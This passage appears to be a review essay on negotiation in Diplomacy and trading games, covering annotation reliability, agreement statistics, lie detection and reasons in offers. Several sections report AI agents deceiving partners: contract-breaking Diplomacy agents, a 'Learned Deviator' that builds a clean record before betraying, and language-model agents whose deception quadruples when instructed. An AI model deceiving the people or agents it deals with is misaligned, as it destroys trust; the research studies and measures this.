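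| Label | Share of sentences with it | Accuracy of best classifier | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | F1 on the rarer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other player's move | 10% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Speaker's move | 25% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Recipient's move | 45% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Friendliness | 65% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning | 79% | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

The classifier for talk about another player's move is the most accurate, but a program that always answered no would be nearly as accurate. The classifier for the recipient's move beats such a program by a much wider margin. The classifier chosen for reasoning is less accurate than a program that always answers yes.

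The reported precision (0.799) and recall (0.852) for sentences with reasoning make it possible to work out what happened in a typical 1,000 sentences.

| | Classifier answers "reasoning" | Classifier answers "no reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| 792 sentences with reasoning | 675 | 117 |
| 208 sentences without reasoning | 170 | 38 |

The classifier labels 713 sentences correctly, an accuracy of 0.71, but it finds only 38 of the 208 sentences without reasoning, a recall of 0.18. It labels 155 sentences "no reasoning", so its precision is 0.25. These figures give an F1 of about 0.21, close to the reported 0.20. Picking 155 sentences at random would find about 32 without reasoning, so the classifier is barely better than chance at finding them.

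Other methods did no better overall. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, reached an accuracy of 0.79 by predicting "reasoning" almost every time, and its F1 on the rarer label was below 0.01. A logistic regression based on style features had a higher F1 on that label, 0.34, but a lower accuracy, 0.56.

Jaidka and colleagues used their classifiers to label the whole corpus before testing which strategies were associated with trust, so their findings about reasoning deserve less confidence than those about the other labels.

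The crowd workers' labels were probably part of the problem, since reasoning was the only label the linguists did not redo. *Improving User Behavior Prediction* (Ng, Jaidka and colleagues, 2024) trained classifiers on the original crowd labels for all four categories. No classifier using only the text had an F1 above 0.52, averaged over the yes and no answers. Four of the language models had identical scores on every label, almost exactly what a program would get by always giving the more common answer. Jaidka and colleagues' best classifiers scored 0.74 to 0.80 on the same measure with the linguists' labels. The linguists also had clearer definitions and fewer repeated sentences, so better annotators may not account for the whole improvement.

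### Why the crowd workers disagreed

For 11,366 sentences, Ng and colleagues recorded how many tasks each annotator had completed, as a sign of fatigue, and how many seconds a task took, as a sign of rushing. They did not test how annotators understood the messages, although Li and colleagues cite them for the claim that annotators interpreted the messages differently and so produced inconsistent labels.

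Agreement was lower on sentences whose annotators had completed more tasks (a correlation of -0.44), but was hardly related to the time they took (0.04). People may label less carefully as they tire, or careless workers may take on more tasks. The correlation with tasks completed accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in agreement. The time measure is crude because recorded times ran from 5 seconds to almost three hours, and the longest presumably include breaks.

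Another comparison by Ng and colleagues complicates the fatigue explanation. They asked workers to rate the grammar of 960 short political arguments. Some held Amazon's "Master's" qualification, which marks workers with a good record. These workers completed an average of 620 tasks and took 378 seconds per task, while ordinary workers completed about 10 and took 1,336 seconds per task. Ng and colleagues nevertheless describe the Master's workers' annotations as more consistent, which suggests that doing many tasks quickly can be a sign of skill as well as haste.

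Ng and colleagues also gave their classifiers this information about the annotators, to see if it helped predict whether a recipient would believe a message. One neural network's F1 was 0.38 without it, 0.45 with the number of tasks, 0.49 with the time taken and 0.55 with the annotators' agreement. The agreement measure helped more than the measures of how tired or hurried the annotators were.

Some disagreements may still be honest differences of interpretation. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, point out that the usual methods for combining conflicting labels treat disagreements as errors, which other researchers have begun to question. "Why would France help us?" could be a sincere question or an argument that France won't help, and a careful annotator who sees only that sentence cannot tell which. Asking the same workers to label the same sentences again after a rest would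 help distinguish slips from differences of interpretation, because slips should change between attempts and settled interpretations should not.

### A language model as judge

Li and colleagues tested three open-weight models with about eight billion parameters each, small even when they did the work: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model received one message at a time and gave a yes or no for all eight tactics. Li and colleagues compared four prompts:

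- a plain request to judge the eight tactics;
- the request with examples of each tactic from expert annotators;
- the instructions written for the crowd workers, with definitions and rules for deciding;
- those instructions together with the examples.

For comparison, three researchers from Li's team labelled 128 randomly chosen messages from the corpus that Jaidka and colleagues used, following the crowd workers' instructions. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement among the three averaged 0.678, which is moderate by the thresholds Li and colleagues use (0.61 for moderate, 0.80 for substantial), so even these experts often disagreed.

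The prompt mattered more than the choice of model. With the plain request, all three models fell well below the experts' standard. Instructions consistently raised agreement with the experts, and examples raised it most. Qwen3 with instructions and examples had the highest average. The crowd workers agreed with the experts less than the models did, and their agreement was below the threshold of 0.61.

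Apologies and compliments were the easiest tactics to label, and reassurance scored around 0.80. Rapport, reasoning, game moves and shared information were in the middle. Personal thoughts were unsurprisingly the hardest, because players constantly write "I think" before a prediction or a proposal, and a labeller has to decide each time whether the words express a personal thought or merely soften a plan.

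Li and colleagues then used Qwen3 to label the 4,000 games. The score they report for it is probably slightly too high, because they chose the best of twelve combinations of model and prompt and scored it on the same 128 messages. Those messages came from ten games among recruited players, whereas the 4,000 games came from webDiplomacy, a public website where people may write differently. A tactic that appears in 5% of messages would appear in only about six of the 128, too few to show how often Qwen3 misses it.

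### Agreement, kappa and AC1

The simplest way to check a judge is to count how often it gives the same answer as a person. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a set of tests of planning and social reasoning, does this for a different set of Diplomacy labels assigned by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its researchers also labelled 5% of the negotiation messages and agreed with the model 91.67% to 100% of the time, depending on the label. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was. If 5% of messages contain an apology, a judge that always answers "no" will agree with a perfect annotator 95% of the time.

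Kappa and AC1 both try to correct for this. Each subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and divides by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

They differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, the version for two raters, assumes that each rater answers yes or no at random, at that rater's usual rates. If the raters say yes to shares *a* and *b* of the messages, chance agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). AC1 uses the average share of yes answers, *q*, and sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*). This is largest, at 0.5, when yes and no are equally common, and shrinks towards zero as either answer becomes rare.

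Suppose two raters look for apologies in 100 messages.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 2 | 3 |
| Rater A: no | 3 | 92 |

They agree on 94 messages, and each says yes to 5.

| Measure | Chance agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Not considered | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 | (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095 = 0.37 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 | (0.94 − 0.095) ÷ 0.905 = 0.93 |

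Both figures, 0.94 and 0.93, are high even though the raters disagree about most of the apologies. At least one rater saw an apology in eight messages, but both saw one in only two of those. Nearly all of their agreement comes from the 92 messages in which neither saw an apology.

Kappa reflects that problem, but a reader who sees only 0.37 might think the raters disagreed often, when they differed on only six of 100 messages. If apologies had appeared in half the messages and the raters had still differed on six, three each way, kappa and AC1 would both have been 0.88. Kappa is also unstable when there are few positive cases. If Rater B had agreed with Rater A about one more apology, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.52.

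Li and colleagues chose AC1 because most of their tactics were rare, and kappa can be low in such cases even when raters agree on most items. They also computed Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, and it was lower. They defend AC1 by pointing to tables in which the experts' answers usually match, but those matches include cases where the experts agreed on "no", as do the 94 matches in the example.

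AC1 can be high even when a judge never finds the tactic. If Rater A says yes to five messages and Rater B always says no, they agree on the other 95. Kappa is then 0, but AC1 is 0.95, higher than for the two raters who both found the same two apologies. Apologies and compliments were both rare, so their high scores may come largely from messages that plainly contained neither. Personal thoughts were also rare but had the lowest agreement, so the labellers must have disagreed about them quite often.

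Kappa and AC1 differ widely for the reasoning classifier. Its kappa, calculated from the table of 1,000 sentences, is about 0.04, close to chance. Its AC1 is about 0.59, just below Li and colleagues' threshold for moderate agreement. For any single tactic, precision and recall on the rarer answer are more informative than either score, because they show how many cases a labeller found, missed and wrongly identified.

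How well a model's labels score also depends on how people check them. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used a language model to assign 41 persuasion strategies to the charity conversations that Wang and colleagues had collected. An expert who reviewed 100 of the model's labels accepted 84. The researchers also compared the model's labels with the original human ones, after reducing both schemes to three categories: appeals, questions, and everything else. Kappa was only 0.507, although three broad categories should be much easier to agree on than 41 narrow ones. Part of the difference probably comes from using different measures, but an expert who sees the model's answer first may also accept a label they would not have chosen, particularly when the alternatives are as close as an emotional appeal and an appeal to empathy.

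## Self-disclosure and shared information

A labeller can mark a sentence as revealing a plan without knowing whether the plan is real or whether anybody believed it. Both can be doubted in Diplomacy. The listener wants the same supply centres as the speaker and could use an honest plan against the speaker, who can invent a plan as easily as reveal one. Yet players constantly tell each other what they intend to do and what others have told them, and they would be unlikely to do so if nobody ever believed it.

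### Why a rival might believe a disclosed plan

Jaidka and colleagues describe trust as taking a personal risk, when safer actions are available, out of confidence in what someone else will do. France takes such a risk when it tells Italy that it plans to attack Munich, because Italy could use the plan against France. A player who expected to be exploited would probably keep quiet, so Italy can read the disclosure as a sign that France wants to cooperate.

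When France tells Italy that it plans to attack Germany, it takes a risk only if the plan is true, and Italy cannot judge that from how frank France sounds. France is more convincing when Italy can see on the board that it has made itself vulnerable. If France moved a fleet away from the Italian coast last turn, it has already given something up, and the move fits its stated plan.

The orders are a better test of what a player has announced. Players reveal them minutes later, and everyone can read France's order to attack Munich even if the attack fails. Each announcement that France honours gives Italy more reason to believe the next one. But when Italy has to decide whether to believe a new promise, it can only check earlier ones.

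A disclosure also invites one in return. If Italy answers by sharing its own planned orders, each player has information it could use against the other, and each can soon check whether the other kept its word. If Italy only replies that the plan sounds good, France learns that Italy may be unwilling to share its own plans.

Information about a third player and personal disclosure work differently, as a few things France might tell Italy show.

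| What France tells Italy | What France risks if it is true | When Italy can check it |
|---|---|---|
| It will attack Munich from Burgundy | Italy can warn Germany or take Marseilles | When players reveal their orders |
| England said it would move to Belgium | England may find out that France repeats its messages | The orders show whether England moved, but not what it said |
| It finds the game stressful | Italy learns France's mood, but not its orders | Never |

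The last of these is personal disclosure, which may well lead Italy to confide something in return but gives it nothing to attack or verify. *PU-Lie* (2025), a study of automatic lie detection, quotes one lie in which an Italian player asks whether the two players are friends and says that "every single message I've sent you all game has been truth". Its example of a truthful message comes from Turkey, which promises to defend against Italy while its ally moves west. Two messages are too few to show which kind of talk is more honest, but Turkey's ally could check the promise that same turn.

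### How disclosure fails

An invented plan does the most damage when it requires the listener to act. For example, France might persuade Italy to support an attack on Munich that France never orders. France can usually deceive the same player this way only once, and the lie works best if France has been honest until then, because a good record makes a player more believable.

France can also build such a record while revealing little. It might announce that its fleet in Brest is going to the Mid-Atlantic, which Italy would have guessed, and then move it there. An annotator would count the announcement as ethos, and the orders would confirm it, but Italy would know no more about Burgundy than before. Sharing a true plan can also mislead by omission. France may be honest about Munich but not mention its agreement with Austria to attack Venice.

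Leaks are a problem when players share plans and an even bigger one when they share reports about third players, because such reports often come from somebody repeating a private conversation. In one of Jaidka and colleagues' examples, a player writes, "I'm actually sort of running counter-intelligence for England". The recipient gained a source of information but also had good reason to wonder what that source was telling England.

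Reports are hard to check even after the orders are revealed. Suppose France tells Italy that England promised to move to Belgium, and England goes to Holland instead. France may have made up the promise, England may have lied to France, or England may have changed its mind, and the orders look the same in all three cases. Italy's best defence is to compare what several players say, as one player seems to do in another of these examples: "That's not what Austria said to England". This helps only if the sources haven't agreed on a story beforehand.

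### How often players lied, and who noticed

In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) had Diplomacy players record their own lies. Senders marked each message as true or false when they sent it, and recipients marked whether it seemed true. The resulting corpus has 17,289 messages from twelve games, and Jaidka and colleagues took their messages from it.

Lies were rare for a game with a reputation for treachery, at least by the senders' own account. *PU-Lie* puts them at about 4.5% of messages. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which sorted the lies by subject, found that lies about moves made up less than 1.7% of all messages, or well under half of the lies.

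Recipients suspected 4.3% of messages in the part of the corpus that Jaidka and colleagues used, about the same share that senders admitted to faking, but they did not necessarily suspect the right ones. In 1,000 messages with 45 lies, a recipient who picked 43 messages at random would catch about two. Players presumably did better than chance, but *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), which compared a sample of the players' labels with experts' labels, concludes that people are not good at spotting lies. Peskov and colleagues' best model, which used the preceding conversation and the balance of power between the two players, did nearly as well as the players, which is a modest standard.

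*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) attributes people's poor performance at this task to truth bias, a tendency to believe what they hear. The tendency is easy to defend in this corpus, because a player who believed everything would be right more than 95% of the time and would never insult an honest ally. But some mistakes are worse than others, and the few lies about moves probably matter far more than other lies.

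The senders' labels also miss much of what a recipient would call betrayal. In one exchange in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Germany asks France to keep Burgundy clear. France answers "Yes, we can do that", marks the answer as true, and then moves to Burgundy. France may have meant it at the time and changed its mind, but the result for Germany is the same as if France had lied, so even a sincere plan may be unreliable.

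A researcher can catch such cases by comparing messages with orders, but this method also produces errors. In the same study, Italy agreed to retreat from Serbia to Budapest if another player dislodged its army. The program that translated messages into moves recorded this as a promise to move to Serbia and flagged Italy as deceptive when no such move followed. Counts of lies and counts of broken promises therefore measure different things, and each misses some cases.

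### Agents that keep, break and punish agreements

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied negotiation without language in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*. They let pairs of DeepMind agents trained for no-press Diplomacy sign contracts about the coming turn. In one version, the only available contract was a peace agreement that neither agent would enter the other's territory or help anyone else do so. In the other, a contract listed every order that both agents would give, which is about as complete as plan disclosure can get.

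The agents judged a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. They looked for the lists of orders that gave the largest product of the two sides' gains, a rule from game theory called the Nash bargaining solution. A deal that adds 3 percentage points to France's chance of winning and 3 to Italy's (a product of 9) beats one that adds 6 to France's and 1 to Italy's (a product of 6), although the second adds more in total. The rule favours deals that the other side has reason to accept.

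When agents had to keep contracts that set out exact plans, those that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not. With peace contracts, the advantage was at most 56%. Exact plans evidently helped more than a promise of peace, although Kramár and colleagues point out that some other simple contract might have done better than the peace contract.

The researchers then made the contracts non-binding, as agreements in Diplomacy are. Agents that signed contracts and ignored them beat agents that kept them. Another type, the Conditional Deviator, assumed that its partner would keep the contract and chose the orders that would do best if the partner did. It won two to three times as often as the honest agents. Italy would be doing the same if it heard France's plan for Munich and used it to take Marseilles.

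Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents refused to deal with a partner for the rest of the game after one broken contract, which reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, retaliated against a partner that cheated them by ranking their moves by their own chance of winning minus the cheat's. They would give up 2 percentage points of their own chance to take 3 from the cheat's. Where most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

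In the last experiment, Kramár and colleagues studied how a deviator should behave if it knows that it faces punishment. Their "Learned Deviator" kept every contract until the gain from breaking one was large enough and the others' ability to retaliate was low enough, then permanently switched to exploiting its partners. They tuned both thresholds so that it would win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents.

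| | Peace contracts | Contracts listing exact orders |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the Learned Deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of its first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over a Sanctioning Agent, across all games | 1.7% more wins | 1.0% more wins |

Punishment made almost all the communication truthful, which supports the idea that checking orders can make disclosure credible. But a good record does not guarantee future honesty. A partner looking back from turn 81 would have found only kept promises, even though the agent's reason for keeping them was about to disappear. Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes also keep their word until one decisive breach late in the game.

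Punishing cheaters also hurts the punisher's own results when many agents cheat. Sanctioning Agents therefore have some incentive to stop punishing, or to start cheating themselves, so cooperation is only close to stable. They also had an easier job than human players, because a contract specified exactly which orders would violate it, while a promise like "I'll help you in the east" leaves plenty of room to argue about what counts as help.

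The agents had no way to warn each other, and each one punished only the partner that had broken a contract with it. A human player whom Italy has betrayed can tell Germany and Austria at once, and if they believe the report, Italy may lose three partners instead of one. Such warnings are probably the most valuable use of shared information for honest players, though a player can also make a false report to ruin a rival.

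### Deceiving a partner and keeping a deal

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts people and language models into the same negotiations in a simplified relative of the board game *Risk*. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each secretly aims to control two particular regions. They take turns to move and may open one private conversation of up to eight messages per turn. As in Diplomacy, agreements are not binding.

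Promises are harder to check in this game than in Diplomacy because players see only the territories they hold or border, and only the actions that they take or that target them. If Blue promises Yellow that it will attack Green, Yellow may never learn whether Blue did. Both accurate information and lies about other players are therefore more valuable.

Forty students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with AI players only. Their results for "reference agents" are averages over six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and they also tested the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, separately.

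| | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Promises of military support per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with deception | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

People closed fewer deals than the agents did, although the paper's figure is 73.5% in its introduction and detailed results but 83.5% in one passage. They also made simpler deals and rarely promised to send troops to an opponent. The abstract calls them significantly less reliable than the agents, but the gap between 65.4% and 70.2% could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Only the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro supports the claim.

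Gemini deceived its partners more often than the reference agents did, but it also kept more of its agreements. The two measures cover different behaviour, so an agent can hide its objective all game and still carry out every deal. A program checked whether players' later actions matched what they had agreed. A language model judged deception by reading the conversation together with the agent's private reasoning and looking for lies, misleading statements or intentions hidden in bad faith. The researchers had no private reasoning from the human players, so the comparison does not show whether people deceive more or less than the agents.

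For example, in one game Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. After Blue betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue and renewed the alliance to get more support, then betrayed Blue and won. Throughout the game, Yellow could have made accurate proposals for the next turn while concealing the reason for them.

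O'Neill and colleagues next gave the reference agents extra instructions, over 162 starting positions with no human players.

| Extra instruction | Games won | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| Keep to one alliance partner | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Make ambitious demands | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Ask for military support | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
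| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

Telling agents to deceive raised their win rate by about half, to 32.7%. Agents that only asked for more support won 30.9% of the time, about three fewer games in 162, with hardly any extra deception, so deception was not the only way to do better against these opponents. The opponents were also unusually easy to bargain with, since they accepted nearly every deal, and the result doesn't show that the same agents could fool people.

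Deception roughly quadrupled while the share of agreements kept fell by only eight points, so much of the added deception must have concerned something other than promised actions. The agents had been instructed to convince others that actions benefiting the agent were "also in their best interests", which suggests that they gave other players false reasons to act more often than they lied about their own plans.

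Agents that kept to one partner were the most honest and reliable, as one would expect if repeated dealings encourage good faith. But they had been instructed to return to that partner every turn "regardless of circumstances", so some of their loyalty was probably obedience. They also seemed to win less, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

### Messages that make agents more consistent

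A partner can be unreliable without intending to deceive. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) studied four small models, of seven to nine billion parameters, that often changed their action from one round to the next. Each model played ten-round matches against a copy of itself in simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In half of the matches, the players exchanged one-sentence, non-binding messages before every round, and neither saw the other's message before writing its own.

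Players switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. With messages, they also settled on the cooperative outcome more often and earned more. The effect varied widely between models. Qwen and Granite alternated almost every round when they could not talk, and messages nearly ended this. Gemma and Falcon improved by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points, respectively, and messages made them less steady in a few matches framed as social or team situations.

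To test whether the models had learned each other's plans, Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from the recorded games with different text in place of the partner's message. For Qwen, the real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 points and unrelated text lowered it by 7.4, so over half of the immediate effect did not depend on information about the partner. For Falcon, unrelated text lowered it as much as the real message did.

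All the models' responses to a message also depended on the partner's last move. After a cooperative move, a selfish message made Gemma more likely to switch than a message about mutual benefit did. After an uncooperative move, the selfish message made it less likely to switch. Even small models therefore showed a pattern similar to that of a Diplomacy player who judges a promise from Italy by Italy's recent moves.

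None of these results measure honesty, because Lorè and colleagues counted how often a model changed its action without checking whether each action matched the message before it. A model that promised to cooperate before every round and defected in all ten would score as perfectly stable.

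## Giving reasons

Italy's promise to support an attack on Munich is worth little to France unless France would rather attack Munich than do anything else with its army that turn. Players therefore tend to give reasons with their proposals. France can check some of these reasons by looking at the board, which shows whether Munich is weakly defended but not whether Italy will keep its word.

### Three uses under one label

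Players give reasons for at least three purposes. They argue that a move would help the listener, as when a player in Jaidka and colleagues' data writes, "This will improve all of our chances of crushing France quickly". They predict what a third player will do ("I think that England will want to coax me to attack you"). They also excuse past moves. One player in the same corpus apologised for unwelcome orders, saying they had entered them earlier and "then forgot to change them", but privately marked this as a lie.

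Both Diplomacy taxonomies label all three uses of reasons as reasoning, and Jaidka and colleagues even include a complaint that an ally should have given better advice, which is the opposite of an excuse. Li and colleagues find that players who reason more tend to gain more centres (a correlation of 0.18), but because the label is so broad, the correlation can't show which use of reasons is involved.

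The uses often occur together. In another message that its sender marked as a lie, a player offers to move to Picardy if the recipient moves on Belgium, predicts that Germany will attack France too, and concludes, "now's your chance to get a slice of France". The prediction supports the claim that the recipient would benefit.

*Should I Trust You?* counts 27 false excuses among 842 lies in this corpus, but the true number is probably higher because the paper sorted the lies by keyword. A lie counted as a false excuse only if it contained "sorry" or "busy" and none of the words for other categories, such as "move" or "support". An excuse for a broken promise of support would usually mention the support and so be excluded.

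### Checking an offer on the board

In another version of the autumn attack on Munich, Italy has armies in Tyrolia and Piedmont, and Marseilles is empty. Italy proposes that France attack from Burgundy, and promises that its army in Tyrolia will support the attack and its army in Piedmont will stay there. Italy says France will gain a centre and weaken a dangerous neighbour.

If nobody supports the German army, France will indeed take Munich with Italy's help. But France also has to consider alternatives, such as moving the army in Burgundy back to Marseilles, which would stop an Italian attack from Piedmont. The table shows France's change in centres under each plan.

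| France's order | Italy keeps both promises | Italy breaks both and attacks Marseilles |
|---|---|---|
| Burgundy attacks Munich | +1 (takes Munich) | −1 (fails at Munich, loses Marseilles) |
| Burgundy moves to Marseilles | 0 | 0 (the two armies block each other) |

Let *G* be what France gains over its own plan if Italy is honest, *L* what it loses compared with that plan if Italy is not, and *p* the probability that Italy is honest. France should accept if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means:

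*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

With *G* and *L* both equal to 1, the break-even probability is 0.5. France might reasonably require a higher probability, because it can build new units only in its home centres. Marseilles is one of them, so losing it could count as a loss of 2. Germany might also support Munich from Berlin, in which case the attack would fail even with Italy's help.

| What France assumes | *G* | *L* | Break-even probability |
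|---|---|---|---|
| All centres count equally, and nobody supports Munich | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Losing Marseilles counts double | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Losing Marseilles counts double, and Germany supports Munich half the time | 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 |

The people in O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game kept 65.4% of their agreements, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%. At those rates, France could accept a person's offer only under the first set of assumptions, and Gemini's under the first two. But these averages include promises that nobody had much reason to break. With Marseilles empty, Italy has a good reason to break its promise, so France should probably assume a lower rate.

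The three uses of reasons affect different parts of this calculation. Pointing out the benefit of Munich raises *G* if France had underrated it. Predicting that Germany will be too busy with Russia to support Munich raises *G* as well. A prediction can also make France's own plan look worse. If Italy persuades France that Germany will do France half a centre's worth of damage unless France takes Munich, *G* rises to 1.5, *L* stays at 1, and the break-even probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

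An excuse can raise *p*. If Italy's support for France failed last year and Italy can show that an Austrian attack cut it, France has less reason to expect another failure. Italy can also raise *p* by explaining what it would gain from a weaker Germany. Describing only France's gains doesn't raise *p*, and a very generous offer may make France wonder what Italy is after.

### Offers that are too good to be true

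In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues built a lie detector called CTRL-D based on that suspicion. It analyzes messages in which one player asks another to give particular orders. A program translates the proposal into orders for both players, and then part of Meta's agent Cicero estimates how well each player would do under different combinations of orders. Cicero learned to make these estimates through reinforcement learning, by trial and error over many games. The method is "counterfactual" because it compares what would happen if the players kept or broke the deal.

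CTRL-D computes three scores, which are easy to work out for Italy's offer.

| Score | What it compares | Italy's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | The listener's result from accepting and from following its own plan, if the speaker is honest | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Switch | The listener's result from accepting if the speaker is honest and if the speaker is not | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Edge | The deceiver's result if the listener accepts and if the listener follows its own plan | 1 − 0 = 1 |

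An offer is suspicious if it would help the listener if true, hurt them if false, and benefit a liar. Bait equals *G*, but Switch differs from *L* because it measures the fall from the promised result rather than from France's own plan. In this example Switch equals *G* + *L*, so the break-even probability is 1 − Bait ÷ Switch, or 0.5 again. This shortcut works whenever the listener's own plan has the same value whether or not the speaker is honest.

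CTRL-D passes the three scores and a numerical summary of the message's wording to a small neural network instead of calculating a break-even probability. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained the network on messages that their senders had marked as true or false. They tested CTRL-D on 1,000 other messages, 80 of them lies, and compared it with the small language model Llama 3.1, which also received the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender.

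| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Llama, asked whether the message is deceptive | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama, asked whether the expected orders fit the message | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Peskov and colleagues' earlier model | 0.263 | 0.171 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 were lies. Llama, when asked directly, flagged about 455, but 412 of them were truthful. If messages had been flagged at random, 8% of them would have been lies, so Llama did only slightly better than chance. It tended to treat any difference between a proposal and Cicero's expected orders as a contradiction, although a player usually has several sensible moves. A stronger language model might not make that mistake.

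CTRL-D's weakness is that it missed 61 lies. Of these, 41 contained no proposal that the program could translate into orders. A message such as "I'm not sure yet. Lots to think about" can be a lie, but it gives the program nothing to score. Correcting the translations of the other 20 by hand raised recall only to 0.300. The researchers had aimed to maximise recall so that players would question doubtful offers, but CTRL-D rarely gives a warning, though it is nearly always right when it does. The absence of a warning is therefore not good evidence that an offer is honest.

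Its one false alarm was a German proposal to help Russia move into Galicia. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but kept its word. The three scores measure how tempting a lie would be, and an honest player can face the same temptation as a dishonest one.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran the detectors on games from Meta's collection, where reviewers checked flagged messages against the senders' orders. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and 72.7% of those flags were correct. Llama's comparison with expected orders flagged 6.6%, and 28.2% of those were correct. Per 1,000 messages, CTRL-D would give about 10 correct warnings and 4 false ones, while Llama would give about 19 correct and 47 false. Llama therefore caught more broken promises, but a player who acted on its warnings would wrongly distrust many honest allies.

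### Reasons in trading games

To test whether reasons persuade, researchers need to make the same offer with and without a reason. Several experiments have done this in The Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players collect and trade resources such as wheat and clay, and spend them on roads, settlements and cities. The first player to reach 10 points wins.

In *Evaluating Persuasion Strategies and Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Negotiation Dialogue agents* (Keizer, Guhe and colleagues, 2017), experienced players each played one game against three copies of the same trading agent. Some agents could add a reason to an offer, for example that the wheat would let the other player build a settlement immediately. Hand-written rules determined when they did so.

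| Agents' board play | Agents' way of trading | Games | Games won by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | Rules, without reasons | 17 | 29.4% |
| Improved | Rules, with reasons | 15 | 26.7% |
| Improved | Learned by deep reinforcement learning | 11 | 18.2% |
| Improved | Learned from human trades | 9 | 44.4% |
| Original | Rules, with reasons | 10 | 70.0% |

Keizer and colleagues conclude that persuasion improved the agents' results, but acknowledge that the sample is too small for strong claims. People won 4 of 15 games against the agents that gave reasons and 5 of 17 against those that didn't. One more human win in the first group would have reversed the order, so the sample is too small to support even a weak claim. Good board play seems to have mattered much more than persuasion, since people easily beat the persuasive agents that used the older strategy.

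Simulations can supply enough games. In *Persuasion in Complex Games*, Guhe and Lascarides (2014) ran 10,000 games for each version of a persuasive agent. The agent played three opponents, so it would have won 25% of the time without an advantage. Its simplest rule was to give a reason with every trade offer once the leading player had a certain number of points. A more cautious rule was to do so only when the trade would let the agent itself build something immediately.

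Against opponents that accepted every feasible trade that came with a reason, the agent using the simple rule won 37.7% of games and gave about 41 reasons per game, while the agent using the cautious rule won 36.3% and gave about 15. Guhe and Lascarides then made the opponents check whether the trade would really let them build. The simple agent lost its advantage, but the cautious agent kept some of its own. When the cautious agent also stopped bluffing, and gave a reason only if it knew the listener could build, it won about as often against these opponents with roughly a quarter as many reasons.

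Reasons can also turn players against a rival, as in "Don't trade with him! He's about to win!" In a companion study, *The Effectiveness of Persuasion in The Settlers of Catan* (2014), an agent could make the other players stop trading with one opponent. This helped most early in the game and made little difference once the opponent had 8 points. But an early warning is harder to justify. Diplomacy players have the same problem. When Germany has 16 centres, it is easy to argue that it must be stopped, but it may be too late to do so.

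The simulated listeners were programmed to obey. In *Persuasion with Limited Sight*, Lascarides and Guhe (2018) tested how people respond. They showed 49 Catan players a series of positions, asked what they wanted to build, and then offered them a trade that would take away a resource they needed for it. The players accepted 21.9% of these offers when no reason was given, and 33.2% when the offer mentioned something else that the trade would make possible.

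Lascarides and Guhe suggest that the added sentence drew attention to an option the player had overlooked, since nobody can consider every possible move. It didn't argue that this option was better. Acceptance rose from 31.2% to 43.3% among players who had played fewer than 15 games, and from 13.8% to 27.4% among more experienced players. A Diplomacy player has even more moves to consider, so Italy might change France's mind just by pointing out that Munich is weak. But the Catan players didn't know who was making the offer or how that player had behaved before, whereas France would remember how Italy had behaved.

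### Whether any reason will do

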